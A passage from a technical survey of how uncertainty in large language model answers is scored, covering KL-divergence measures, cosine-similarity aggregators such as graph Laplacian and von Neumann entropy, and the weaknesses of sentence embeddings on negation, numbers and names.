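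This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, consisting of curves without an AUROC. Some of the rewordings are also ungrammatical ("father of Yazid III, where was place of death of him?"), so the divergence may partly reflect odd phrasing. The stated rule could never flag a hallucination, because it requires the divergence to exceed 1.0, which Sui and colleagues also give as its maximum. Removing the detector from the full system lowered exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA from 54.5% to 52.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. This suggests that the detector helped somewhat, but it doesn't show that KL divergence would have been worse in its place.

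### Pairwise divergence between language models

Agrawal and colleagues define a measure of disagreement between language models as the token-level KL divergence averaged over all pairs of models. They report accuracies only for other scores, such as log-likelihood and entropy, so their work doesn't show whether this measure predicts errors.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report measurements for next-token prediction on web text, not for question answering. They average the log-probabilities of an ensemble's members and rescale to get a combined prediction, then take the average KL divergence from this prediction to the members. In the example with (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the combined prediction is again (0.5, 0.5) and the divergence is 0.511, the same as the reverse mutual information. To correct for small ensembles, they multiply the divergence by $S/(S-1)$, where $S$ is the number of members.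 This doubles the divergence for a pair, and corrects it in much the same way as leaving out self-pairs.

This version is useful because it equals the reduction in average prediction loss from using the ensemble instead of a single member. It is therefore the part of the members' error that their disagreement reveals, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call visible. The rest of the avoidable error is invisible because it includes mistakes the members share.

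Across 72 comparisons of public models, the visible part shrank with model size $N$ roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0.118 and 0.200 depending on the model family. A model ten times larger thus has 24% to 37% less disagreement. The invisible part shrank faster, by roughly 42% to 53% for a tenfold increase in size, so disagreement makes up a larger share of the avoidable error in larger models. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how predictable web text is in principle. When KL divergence is used as an uncertainty score, a value that is ordinary for a small model may therefore be unusually high for a large one.

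### Taking the chosen answer into account

All of these measures describe a question as a whole, but people usually want to know whether one particular answer is right. This is often the greedy answer, which may not be among the samples. In *Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B on CoQA with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 when the greedy answer was among the samples and 0.38, worse than chance, when it was not.

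Their remedy compares the samples with the chosen answer. They convert the entropy $H$ of the samples into a typical probability, $\tilde P = e^{-H}$, and combine it with the probability $P_G$ of the greedy answer:

$$\text{score} = \tilde P \ln \frac{\tilde P}{P_G}$$

They call this a pointwise KL divergence. Unlike a full KL divergence, it can be negative, because it is only one term of the sum. If the samples have a typical probability of 0.25 and the greedy answer has a probability of 0.5, the score is −0.17, which suggests a right answer. If the greedy answer's probability is 0.05 instead, the score is 0.40, which suggests a wrong one. Ordinary entropy is the same in both cases.

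Lin and colleagues tested the score on 22 combinations of model and dataset, using models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, a temperature of 0.5 and five or ten samples per question. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. Average AUROC rose from 0.671 to 0.769 when they applied the method to semantic entropy, and from 0.657 to 0.787 when they applied it to length-normalized entropy. For Falcon-7B on CoQA, however, applying it to length-normalized entropy lowered AUROC from 0.767 to 0.714.

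The direction of the comparison also mattered. Replacing the original formula with $P_G \ln (P_G / \tilde P)$ gave an average of 0.602 for semantic entropy, worse than with no correction. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the KL formula and how much from including $P_G$, since an improbable answer is more likely to be wrong whatever the samples look like. The main comparison lacks the obvious control, a row for $P_G$ alone.

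## How does cosine similarity between answers become an uncertainty score?

Ten sampled answers form 45 pairs, and each pair has its own cosine. Researchers have proposed many rules for turning such a set of numbers into one. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, divide the work into sampling, comparing and aggregating. With cosine similarity, an embedding step comes before the comparison:

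1. Sample $N$ answers to the same prompt at a temperature above zero. Most of the experiments below use 5, 10 or 20 answers.
2. Embed each answer and scale its vector to length 1, which gives $u_1, \dots, u_N$. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) includes this scaling, which reduces the cosine of two answers to the sum of products $u_i \cdot u_j$.
3. Fill an $N$ by $N$ matrix $S$ with the cosines $S_{ij} = u_i \cdot u_j$. The matrix is symmetric and has ones on its diagonal, where each answer meets itself.
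4. Apply an *aggregator*, the rule that turns the matrix into one uncertainty number.

The comparison function in step 3 and the aggregator in step 4 are separate choices. Several of the aggregators that researchers now use with embeddings first appeared with entailment scores. One practical reason for switching from entailment scores to embeddings is speed. An encoder processes each answer once, so ten answers take ten runs. An entailment model processes two answers together, and its output depends on their order, so the same matrix takes 90 runs.

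Liang and colleagues trace the embedding-based methods to one version of SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 hallucination detector. That version compares answers with BERTScore, which is based on cosines between the embeddings of their words. Most later methods embed the whole answer.

### The mean pairwise cosine

The simplest aggregator is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of different answers. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, call it semantic embedding uncertainty:

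$$U = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Suppose three of four answers agree, with a cosine of 0.95 between each pair, and the fourth has a cosine of 0.60 to each of the others. Three of the six pairs are at 0.95 and three are at 0.60, so the average is 0.775 and the score, which is one minus the average, is 0.225. If the answers split two against two instead, two pairs are at 0.95 and four are at 0.60, so the average falls to 0.717 and the score rises to 0.283.

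Some formulas average over the whole matrix, including the diagonal, which compares each answer with itself. In the three-against-one example, the 16 entries add up to 13.3, so the average is 0.831 and the score is 0.169 instead of 0.225. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that including the diagonal multiplies the score by $(N-1)/N$. This doesn't affect the ranking of questions or the AUROC if every question has the same number of samples. But the factor is 0.8 for five samples and 0.95 for twenty, so a threshold set with one sample size is wrong for another.

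The version with self-pairs has a simple geometric meaning. The average over all $N^2$ entries is the squared length of the average unit vector:

$$\frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u_i \cdot u_j = \Bigl\| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i \Bigr\|^2$$

If all the answer vectors point the same way, their average also has length 1, but if their directions differ, they partly cancel and the average is shorter. In the example, its squared length is 0.831 and its length is about 0.91. The score, one minus the squared length, is also the average squared distance of the unit vectors from their mean, so it is a variance. Leaving out the self-pairs multiplies the score by $N/(N-1)$, the usual correction for estimating a variance from a sample.

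Variance measures how far the answers spread, but not in what pattern. Four answers that all have cosines of 0.717 to each other have the same variance, 0.283, as the two-two split, although the model has four loosely related answers in the first case and two definite answers in the second. Some of the more complicated aggregators can distinguish these cases.

Grewal and colleagues sampled five answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B at temperature 0.5 and encoded them with Sentence-BERT. On three sets of factual questions, their score matched or beat semantic entropy in AUROC. They attribute this to the strictness of entailment. For example, their entailment model did not treat "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body" as equivalent, although their cosine similarity was 0.974. On NQ Open, a set of real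 search queries, the cosine score at its best threshold accepted 74% to 78% of right answers, compared with 56% to 67% for semantic entropy, but it also accepted more wrong answers (22% to 33%, compared with 17% to 23%). The cosine score is therefore somewhat better at ranking but also more lenient, which is a risk if the encoder also places contradictory answers close together.

There are two common variants. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) compares one original answer with each of the other samples, averages the cosines, and rescales the average $c$ to $(c+1)/2$, which lies between 0 and 1. In the three-against-one example, this gives 0.92 if the original is one of the three that agree and 0.80 if it is the odd one out, so the score depends on the particular answer and not just the question. The other variant, Cocoa, multiplies the average dissimilarity by a separate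 measure of the answer's uncertainty, such as its improbability. An improbable answer then gets a low uncertainty score if the other samples mean the same thing, because it is probably just an unusual phrasing.

### Outside encoders and hidden states

The embeddings can also come from the language model itself. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector for every token, called a *hidden state*. *Cleanse* (Joo and Cho, 2025) uses the hidden state of an answer's last token in a middle layer as the answer's embedding. This avoids running a second model, but it requires access to the language model's internals. Hidden states also aren't trained specifically for comparing meanings, as outside encoders are.

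Joo and Cho tested three Llama models and Mistral-7B on two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and CoQA. The plain mean cosine between hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.773. They then used an entailment model to group the answers by meaning and divided the sum of the cosines within groups by the sum over all pairs. A higher fraction means more agreement. It is $2.85/4.65 \approx 0.61$ in the three-against-one example and $1.90/4.30 \approx 0.44$ in the two-two split. Using this fraction as the score raised the average AUROC to 0.803. Most of the gain came from Mistral-7B, where the plain cosine had done worse than word overlap (0.659 against 0.690 on SQuAD). For the Llama models, grouping added only 0.01 to 0.02. Joo and Cho did not test an outside encoder.

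*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) compares an outside encoder with hidden states in models that answer questions about images, using the two largest eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. If ten answers share one meaning, five share another, and the embeddings separate them perfectly, the matrix consists of two blocks of ones and these eigenvalues are 10 and 5. The outside encoder came fairly close, with 8.41 and 3.96. Hidden states from layer 16 gave 11.73 and 1.85, so they separated the two meanings much less clearly. The comparison used 100 samples from one dataset, but the result fits the difference in how the two were trained.

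### Graded similarity and hard grouping

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) forms the groups used in semantic entropy from the distances between answer embeddings, without an entailment model. The groups still have hard boundaries, so two answers are either in the same group or not.

*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin et al., 2024) illustrates what hard boundaries can miss. Two hypothetical models each give ten answers to a question. In both cases, the answers fall into three groups with the same probabilities, so semantic entropy is the same. One model's groups are unrelated, while the other's are similar in meaning and include "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace", two mathematicians known for their work on probability. The paper argues that the second model is less uncertain because its answers fall within a small region of meaning.

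Graded similarity can distinguish two models that have the same semantic entropy. Suppose, to simplify, that each model has only two answers and gives each of them half the time. Semantic entropy is then $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for both models. If the first model's answers, "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace", have a cosine of 0.6 and the second model's answers have a cosine of 0, then one minus the mean cosine, counting self-pairs, is 0.2 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

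It is less obvious that the lower score is the right one. If the correct answer is "Kolmogorov", then "Laplace" is as wrong as an unrelated answer. Graded similarity helps detect errors only if models are right more often when their sampled answers vary among related answers than when they vary among unrelated ones, or if grouping often separates answers that should count as the same.

The second condition is more likely to hold for long answers. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that the number of groups rises with average answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD. Longer answers differ in more details, so fewer pairs entail each other. When each of the ten answers is in its own group, the count-based version of semantic entropy is $\ln 10$ whatever the question, so it can't distinguish between such questions.

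### Degree, eccentricity and Laplacian eigenvalues

Lin, Trivedi and Sun treat the answers as nodes of a graph and weight the edge between two answers by their similarity $w_{ij}$. They built their three aggregators on entailment probabilities and on Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two answers combined. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

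The *degree* of an answer is the sum of its similarities to all $N$ answers, including itself: $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$. The uncertainty of the question is

$$U_{\mathrm{Deg}} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (N - d_i)$$

With cosines as the weights, the degree-based score equals the mean score with self-pairs included, which is 0.169 in the three-against-one example. The degree also gives each answer a confidence score, $d_i/N$, which is 0.875 for each of the three answers that agree and 0.70 for the fourth.

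The second aggregator estimates how many meanings there are. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, the normalized *graph Laplacian* is $L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$, and the score adds up how far its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ fall below 1:

$$U_{\mathrm{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

When similarity is 1 within each group of answers and 0 between groups, the result is exactly the number of groups. With intermediate similarities, the result can fall between whole numbers. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, ten answers to a question about which band two musicians belonged to scored slightly above 2, and ten answers about a singer's cause of death scored almost 6.

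For a matrix of cosines, this formula reduces to $\sum_i 1/d_i$, provided that all the degrees are positive. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the maximum in the formula leaves every term unchanged and the sum is the trace of $D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$. The three-against-one example scores 1.21 and the two-two split 1.27, although both contain two meanings. A cosine of 0.60 between answers that disagree is enough to make the graph look almost like a single group. This aggregator therefore works poorly with an encoder that rarely gives low cosines, unless the similarities are first stretched over a wider range.

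*Eccentricity* uses the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the answers. If $v_j$ is the position of answer $j$ and $\bar v$ the average position, then

$$U_{\mathrm{Ecc}} = \bigl\| [\, v_1 - \bar v, \; \dots, \; v_N - \bar v \,] \bigr\|_2$$

An answer's distance from the center also measures how unusual it is. Lin and colleagues had to construct positions for the answers because an entailment model gives only similarities. An encoder gives positions directly, and the average squared distance from their center is again the simple cosine score.

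Lin and colleagues evaluated these aggregators by discarding the most uncertain questions a few at a time and averaging the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. This average is the *area under the accuracy-rejection curve* (AUARC). For a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA with 20 samples per question, random rejection would give 61.2% and perfect rejection 87.0%. With entailment scores, degree reached 85.3%, the eigenvalues 85.0% and eccentricity 84.7%, compared with 79.2% for semantic entropy. With Llama 2, semantic entropy was slightly ahead, at 94.0% against 93.1% for each of the other three. They concluded that the choice of similarity matters more than the choice of aggregator.

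Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2024), in *CSS*, apply the same three aggregators to embeddings instead of entailment scores. They embed the answers with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They multiply two embeddings coordinate by coordinate, as in a cosine, but keep the products as a vector instead of adding them up. They then compress this vector from 512 dimensions to 64 and derive the similarity from the result. On average, AUARC was 1.5% to 2% higher than with entailment scores.

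Much of the gain may come from the compression. For eccentricity with GPT-3.5 on CoQA, AUARC was 83.9% with entailment scores, 84.2% with uncompressed CLIP features and 87.3% after compression. The choice of encoder made little difference in a test on TriviaQA without compression, where AUROC was 0.862 with BERT (a general-purpose language encoder), 0.870 with Sentence-BERT and 0.872 with CLIP.

### Von Neumann entropy

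Nikitin and colleagues combine graded similarity with an entropy. They start with a *kernel*, a symmetric similarity matrix without negative eigenvalues, and scale it so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ then also add up to 1, like probabilities, and their entropy is the *von Neumann entropy*, a measure from quantum physics:

$$H_{\mathrm{VN}}(K) = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k$$

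If similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the samples. Their entropy is then the ordinary entropy over groups, so semantic entropy is a special case of this score. For two equally common answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. In the simplified example, the entropy is 0.693 for the unrelated answers and 0.50 for "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace".

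We only need to divide a matrix of cosines by $N$ to get a valid kernel. The table shows the results of three aggregators for the earlier examples and for four answers whose pairwise cosines are all 0.717. Only the von Neumann entropy differs between the last two columns.

| Aggregator | Three against one | Two against two | All pairs at 0.717 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus mean cosine, without self-pairs | 0.225 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
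| Laplacian eigenvalues | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Von Neumann entropy | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Nikitin and colleagues built a graph from entailment verdicts instead of cosines. Each pair of answers is judged in both directions, and each verdict adds 1 to the edge weight for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. They then turned the graph into a *heat kernel*, $K = e^{-tL}$, where $L = D - W$ is the unnormalized Laplacian. The kernel describes how heat placed on one answer would spread to the others along the edges in time $t$, so two answers can count as similar because both resemble a third. At $t = 0.3$, the entropy is about 0.15 for ten answers that all entail each other and $\ln 10$, about 2.30, for ten that all contradict each other.

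The experiments covered 60 combinations of 12 models and five datasets, with ten samples per question at temperature 1. The heat kernel beat the baselines in most of them. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the heat kernel's average AUROC over the five datasets was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. For Falcon 40B Instruct, the averages were 0.79 and 0.75.

In October 2026, Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, replaced the entailment verdicts with embeddings and kept the rest of the method. They put the question in front of each answer before embedding it, and convert the distance between two embeddings into an edge weight:

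$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|e_i - e_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos(e_i, e_j)$, so the weight is a function of the cosine, and a very steep one if $\sigma$ is small. The best value they tried was 0.1, which was also the smallest. At that value, a cosine of 0.99 becomes a weight of 0.37, a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.007, and a cosine of 0.60 is practically zero. Average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.75 as $\sigma$ rose to 0.7, where a cosine of 0.60 still has a weight of 0.44. The shared question probably pushes all the cosines up, which would make a steep function useful. Still, the best-performing version comes close to a test of whether two answers are nearly identical, which is much more like hard grouping than the Kolmogorov example suggests.

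Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, with models of about 7 billion parameters, the embedding version had an average AUROC of 0.793 and beat the entailment version in 24. The six exceptions were the six models' results on SVAMP, a set of elementary math problems whose answers differ mainly in their numbers. Semantic entropy, which uses hard grouping by entailment, averaged 0.792 in the same experiments, so the embedding version did about as well with less computation. Its average may be too high, however, because Sankalpana and colleagues chose $\sigma$ on the same datasets they used for the evaluation.

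### Spectral decomposition

The von Neumann entropy can also replace ordinary entropy when splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* introduces a method called Spectral Uncertainty, which does this for samples from several clarifications of a question. Let $K_c$ be the scaled kernel of the answers to clarification $c$, $C$ the number of clarifications, and $K_{\text{all}}$ the scaled kernel of all the answers together:

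$$\underbrace{H_{\mathrm{VN}}(K_{\text{all}})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} H_{\mathrm{VN}}(K_c)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\Bigl( H_{\mathrm{VN}}(K_{\text{all}}) - \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} H_{\mathrm{VN}}(K_c) \Bigr)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

In the earlier example, the answers to "When did the war end?" were all "1918" for one clarification and all "1945" for the other. With hard grouping, the aleatoric part was 0.693 nats. If the kernel gives the two years a similarity of 0.6, the aleatoric part falls to 0.50 nats. The epistemic part is zero in both cases.

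Unlike the graph methods and the original heat kernel, this method used sentence embeddings from the start. It used the same exponential function of distance as Sankalpana and colleagues. Its aleatoric part recognized ambiguous questions better than the hard-grouping version did. On AmbigInst, a set of ambiguous instructions, AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.864 for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and from 0.697 to 0.860 for Llama 4 Maverick. On AmbigQA, which contains real questions, it rose from 0.635 to 0.692 for Phi-4 but only from 0.595 to 0.604 for Llama 4 Maverick.

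The fairest comparison for error prediction is again with the hard-grouping version, because both use up to 100 answers per question (ten for each of up to ten clarifications), while the other baselines use ten. The total score improved AUROC over that version by 0.02 on TriviaQA for both models, but made almost no difference on Natural Questions, the source of NQ Open. Graded similarity therefore helped much more with detecting ambiguity than with detecting errors.

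### Nearest neighbors

An average over all pairs is sensitive to outliers. If the fourth answer in the three-against-one example is complete nonsense, with a cosine of 0 to the others instead of 0.60, the mean score jumps from 0.225 to 0.525, although the other three answers agree as much as before. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this effect by giving more weight to each answer's closest neighbors:

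$$\mathrm{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left( \frac{f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau} \right)$$

Here $f$ is any comparison function. When $\tau$ is small, the largest exponential dominates the sum inside the logarithm, so dissimilar answers barely affect the score. With cosines and $\tau = 0.1$, replacing the fourth answer with nonsense raises the score by only about 0.02, whereas the scores for four identical answers and four unrelated ones differ by 1.39. When $\tau$ is large, the score ranks questions almost exactly as the plain average does.

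The main results compare answers using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, rather than cosine or entailment scores. For six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, average AUROC over five question-answering datasets was 0.80 to 0.84, which was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than for the count-based version of semantic entropy.

The nearest-neighbor idea probably isn't responsible for this gain. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC barely changed between $\tau = 1$ (0.832) and $\tau = 100$ (0.830), where the score is practically an average over pairs. A separate baseline that also averages ROUGE-L over pairs reached only 0.79, so some other difference between the two implementations probably matters more than how the similarities are combined.

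Nguyen and colleagues tried cosine similarity between embeddings in a smaller test with Phi-3-mini, a model of about 4 billion parameters. They used a rejection measure on which 0 is random and 1 is ideal. For translation, cosine scored 0.62 and ROUGE-L scored 0.63. For summaries, cosine did worse than ROUGE-L, with 0.22 against 0.26. It still did worse, with 0.56 against 0.64, when BERTScore replaced ROUGE-L as the measure of summary quality.

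### Convex hulls and volumes

Other methods use the positions of the answers in the embedding space instead of their pairwise similarities. Catak and Kuzlu (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models Through Convex Hull Analysis*, embed the answers with BERT and project them onto the two dimensions in which they vary most. A clustering algorithm then joins points that lie within a certain radius of each other and discards isolated ones. Each cluster has a *convex hull*, the smallest convex polygon that contains all its points, and the uncertainty score is the total area of the hulls:

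$$A = \sum_{c} \mathrm{Area}\bigl(\mathrm{hull}(c)\bigr)$$

With GPT-3.5, the average hull area for prompts meant to be confusing rose from 1.25 at temperature 0.25 to 8.93 at temperature 1, while for easy prompts it rose from 0.70 to 2.70. The area therefore varies with temperature and type of prompt, but these results don't show whether it predicts errors. Part of the increase comes from the method itself, because the clustering radius in the published formula equals the temperature. At higher temperatures, the algorithm discards fewer points and draws larger hulls around the rest.

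Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* that two dimensions are too few and that adding up the areas of separate clusters ignores the distance between them. If half of the answers are "1918" and half are "1945", both clusters are tiny and so is the total area, even though the answers disagree.

Their own score, Geometric Volume, keeps more dimensions and draws one hull around all the answers. A method called archetypal analysis finds $K$ extreme points such that every answer is approximately a weighted average of them. If the columns of $E$ are the $m = K - 1$ vectors from one of these points to each of the others, then

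$$\mathrm{Vol} = \frac{1}{m!} \sqrt{\det(E^{\top} E)}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{m} \ln(\mathrm{Vol} + \epsilon)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. For example, with three extreme points and edges of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, the hull is a triangle of area 6. An earlier score, Semantic Volume, measures the parallelepiped formed by the embedding vectors. Phillips and colleagues prove that a parallelepiped on the same edges is $m!$ times as large as their hull, so it gives a looser bound on the entropy. But for a fixed number of extreme points, this factor is the same for every question, so it doesn't change the ranking. Phillips and colleagues report that their method matches or outperforms earlier ones on short-answer questions and outperforms them on medical questions.

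The theoretical argument for using the hull's volume is that the entropy of a distribution inside the hull cannot exceed the logarithm of that volume. The entropy reaches this limit only if the answers are spread evenly through the hull, and in practice they usually cluster. The hull's volume also depends on where the outermost answers are, not on how many answers lie near them. One stray answer out of ten can therefore enlarge the hull about as much as five stray answers can, whereas the mean pairwise cosine gives a single stray answer much less weight.

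## Does cosine similarity detect factual disagreement?

All the aggregators above take the pairwise similarities as given. They can predict errors only if answers that disagree on the facts have lower similarities than answers that agree. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" contradict each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", but they share a topic, a sentence structure and three of their four words. Developers mostly train and test encoders for tasks such as search and sorting texts by subject, and for those tasks the two sentences are similar.

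General-purpose encoders also usually process each answer without the question. "He moved to Paris in 1921" and "He moved to Madrid in 1921" give the same answer to "When did he move?" but conflicting answers to "Where did he move?" An encoder that sees only the answers gives the pair the same cosine similarity in both cases.

### Negation, numbers and names

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested encoders on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, adding a negated copy of the first sentence to each pair. People considered "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" nearly equivalent. The encoder bge-base gave this pair a cosine similarity of 0.88, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.96. Among pairs rated 0.8 to 1, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation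 than to its near-paraphrase in about 23% of cases. Among pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer in 52% of cases.

Long sentences make this worse because the negation is a smaller part of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of more than 40 words about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96, and also negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98.

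The embeddings contain some of the information that cosine similarity misses. Cao improved negation detection without retraining the encoders by giving more weight to the dimensions most sensitive to negation.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in the number, here 20% and 5%. They counted how often the right answer had the higher cosine similarity with the question. The average over 13 encoders was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. For four-digit whole numbers, the format of most years, it was exactly 50%. This test is harder than comparing two sampled answers, because the encoder has to represent that 20 is more than 15, not just that 20 and 5 differ. Still, the result is consistent with the finding that the embedding version of the heat kernel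 did worse than the entailment version only on elementary math problems.

Changing names has a larger effect. *What is in a name?* (2025) replaced only the names of people in texts about books and compared the resulting versions. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.75 with one encoder and 0.91 with another, so the size of the measured effect depends on the encoder.

### Four tests on sampled answers

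In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested comparison functions on answers from Llama-3.1-8B to questions from NQ-Open. For the first test, they took correct answers and had the model replace the key fact with a plausible wrong one. For example, it replaced Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace in "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin and published in 1859". For the second, they looked for a right and a wrong answer to the same question that ended in the same four words, and compared the hidden states at the final token. The other two tests used pairs of correct answers. One paired the shortest and longest of 20 samples, and the other paired a full sentence with the bare reference answer, such as "Paris".

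The table gives the mean score for each test. Three of the tests have 1,000 pairs each, but the second test has only 491 because few answers met the condition. The last column is for an encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained.

| Pairs | Ideal score | Existing comparison functions | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different key fact | Low | 0.91 (outside encoder) | 0.45 |
| Different fact, same ending | Low | 0.87 (hidden states) | 0.35 |
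| Shortest and longest correct answer | High | 0.29 (entailment model) | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare answer | High | 0.36 (outside encoder), 0.27 (entailment model) | 0.57 |

The most damaging result for cosine similarity is that the same outside encoder gave contradictory answers in the same form an average cosine of 0.91, but equivalent answers in different forms an average of only 0.36. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five of them "The capital is Paris" and five "The capital is Madrid". If identical answers have a cosine of 1 and the others 0.91, the mean pairwise cosine distance (one minus cosine) is 0.05. Now suppose another model always answers Paris, five times in a full sentence and five times in a single word, with a cosine of 0.36 between the two forms. Its mean distance is about 0.36, so it looks about seven times as uncertain as the model that contradicts itself.

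Cosine scores can predict errors when all the answers have the same form, because even a drop from 1 to 0.91 is then enough to rank the questions correctly. The ranking becomes less reliable when the form varies. A prompt that asks for short answers can partly prevent this variation.

The entailment model's 0.29 is an average over both directions. A short answer doesn't entail the extra details in a long one, so the low score is partly correct. But a model that always detected entailment from the long answer to the short one would have averaged at least 0.5. The test also uses the most extreme pair from 20 samples. In a check of more typical answers, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) used an entailment model to group ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 100 Natural Questions items. Claude 4.5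 judged the groups, people reviewed its judgments, and 94% of the groupings were right. Entailment models therefore seem to work well for short answers and much worse when length varies a lot.

### Why a raw cosine has no fixed meaning

Whether a cosine of 0.91 is high depends on the encoder. Cao found that sentence pairs people rated as nearly unrelated (0 to 0.2) had cosines between 0.2 and 0.8 with most encoders, and between 0.6 and 1 with the E5 family. Two texts with an E5 cosine of 0.75 may therefore be unrelated.

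For some embeddings, the problem is more basic. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models of the kind that recommend films. These models learn a vector for every user and every item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. With one common training objective, you can multiply any coordinate by a constant in all the item vectors and divide the same coordinate by that constant in all the user vectors without changing the predictions.

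The cosines between items do change. Suppose two items have the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate gives $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, with a cosine of

$$\frac{3 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{10} \, \sqrt{10}} = 0.8$$

Tripling the second coordinate instead gives −0.8. All three versions fit the data equally well, so the data can't determine which cosine is right. Steck and colleagues show that, in one special case, a valid solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. A second common objective, which penalizes large user and item vectors separately, doesn't allow this rescaling. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models.

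*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault. Requiring every vector to have length 1 during training rules out the rescaled solutions, because vectors like $(3, 1)$ are too long. Many sentence encoders are trained this way, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Scaling the vectors to length 1 only after training isn't enough, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions.

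This reply is convincing for sentence encoders, but it doesn't apply to hidden states, which models learn in order to predict tokens. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the general point that an invertible linear transformation of a representation space preserves all the information in it but changes the cosines. Even when the cosine is uniquely determined, it measures whatever the encoder learned to treat as similar, which may be the topic rather than factual agreement.

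Interpreting a cosine therefore requires typical values from the same encoder for answers known to agree and answers known to disagree, ideally to the same kind of question and in the same style. If agreeing answers average 0.95 and disagreeing ones 0.85, a cosine of 0.90 is halfway between. Rescaling all the cosines against these values doesn't change the AUROC of the mean pairwise score, but it matters for setting thresholds, comparing encoders and using aggregators that depend on absolute values. It can't help if the two ranges largely overlap, or if disagreeing answers score higher than agreeing ones, as in the tests by Hoche and colleagues.

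### An encoder trained on right and wrong answers

Hoche and colleagues address this by training an encoder to compare answers to the same question. They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one.

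Each training example consists of two right answers, $a$ and $p$, and a wrong answer $n$ to the same question. The encoder reads the question together with each answer, and training minimizes

$$\max\bigl(0, \; \cos(a, n) - \cos(a, p) + 0.2\bigr)$$

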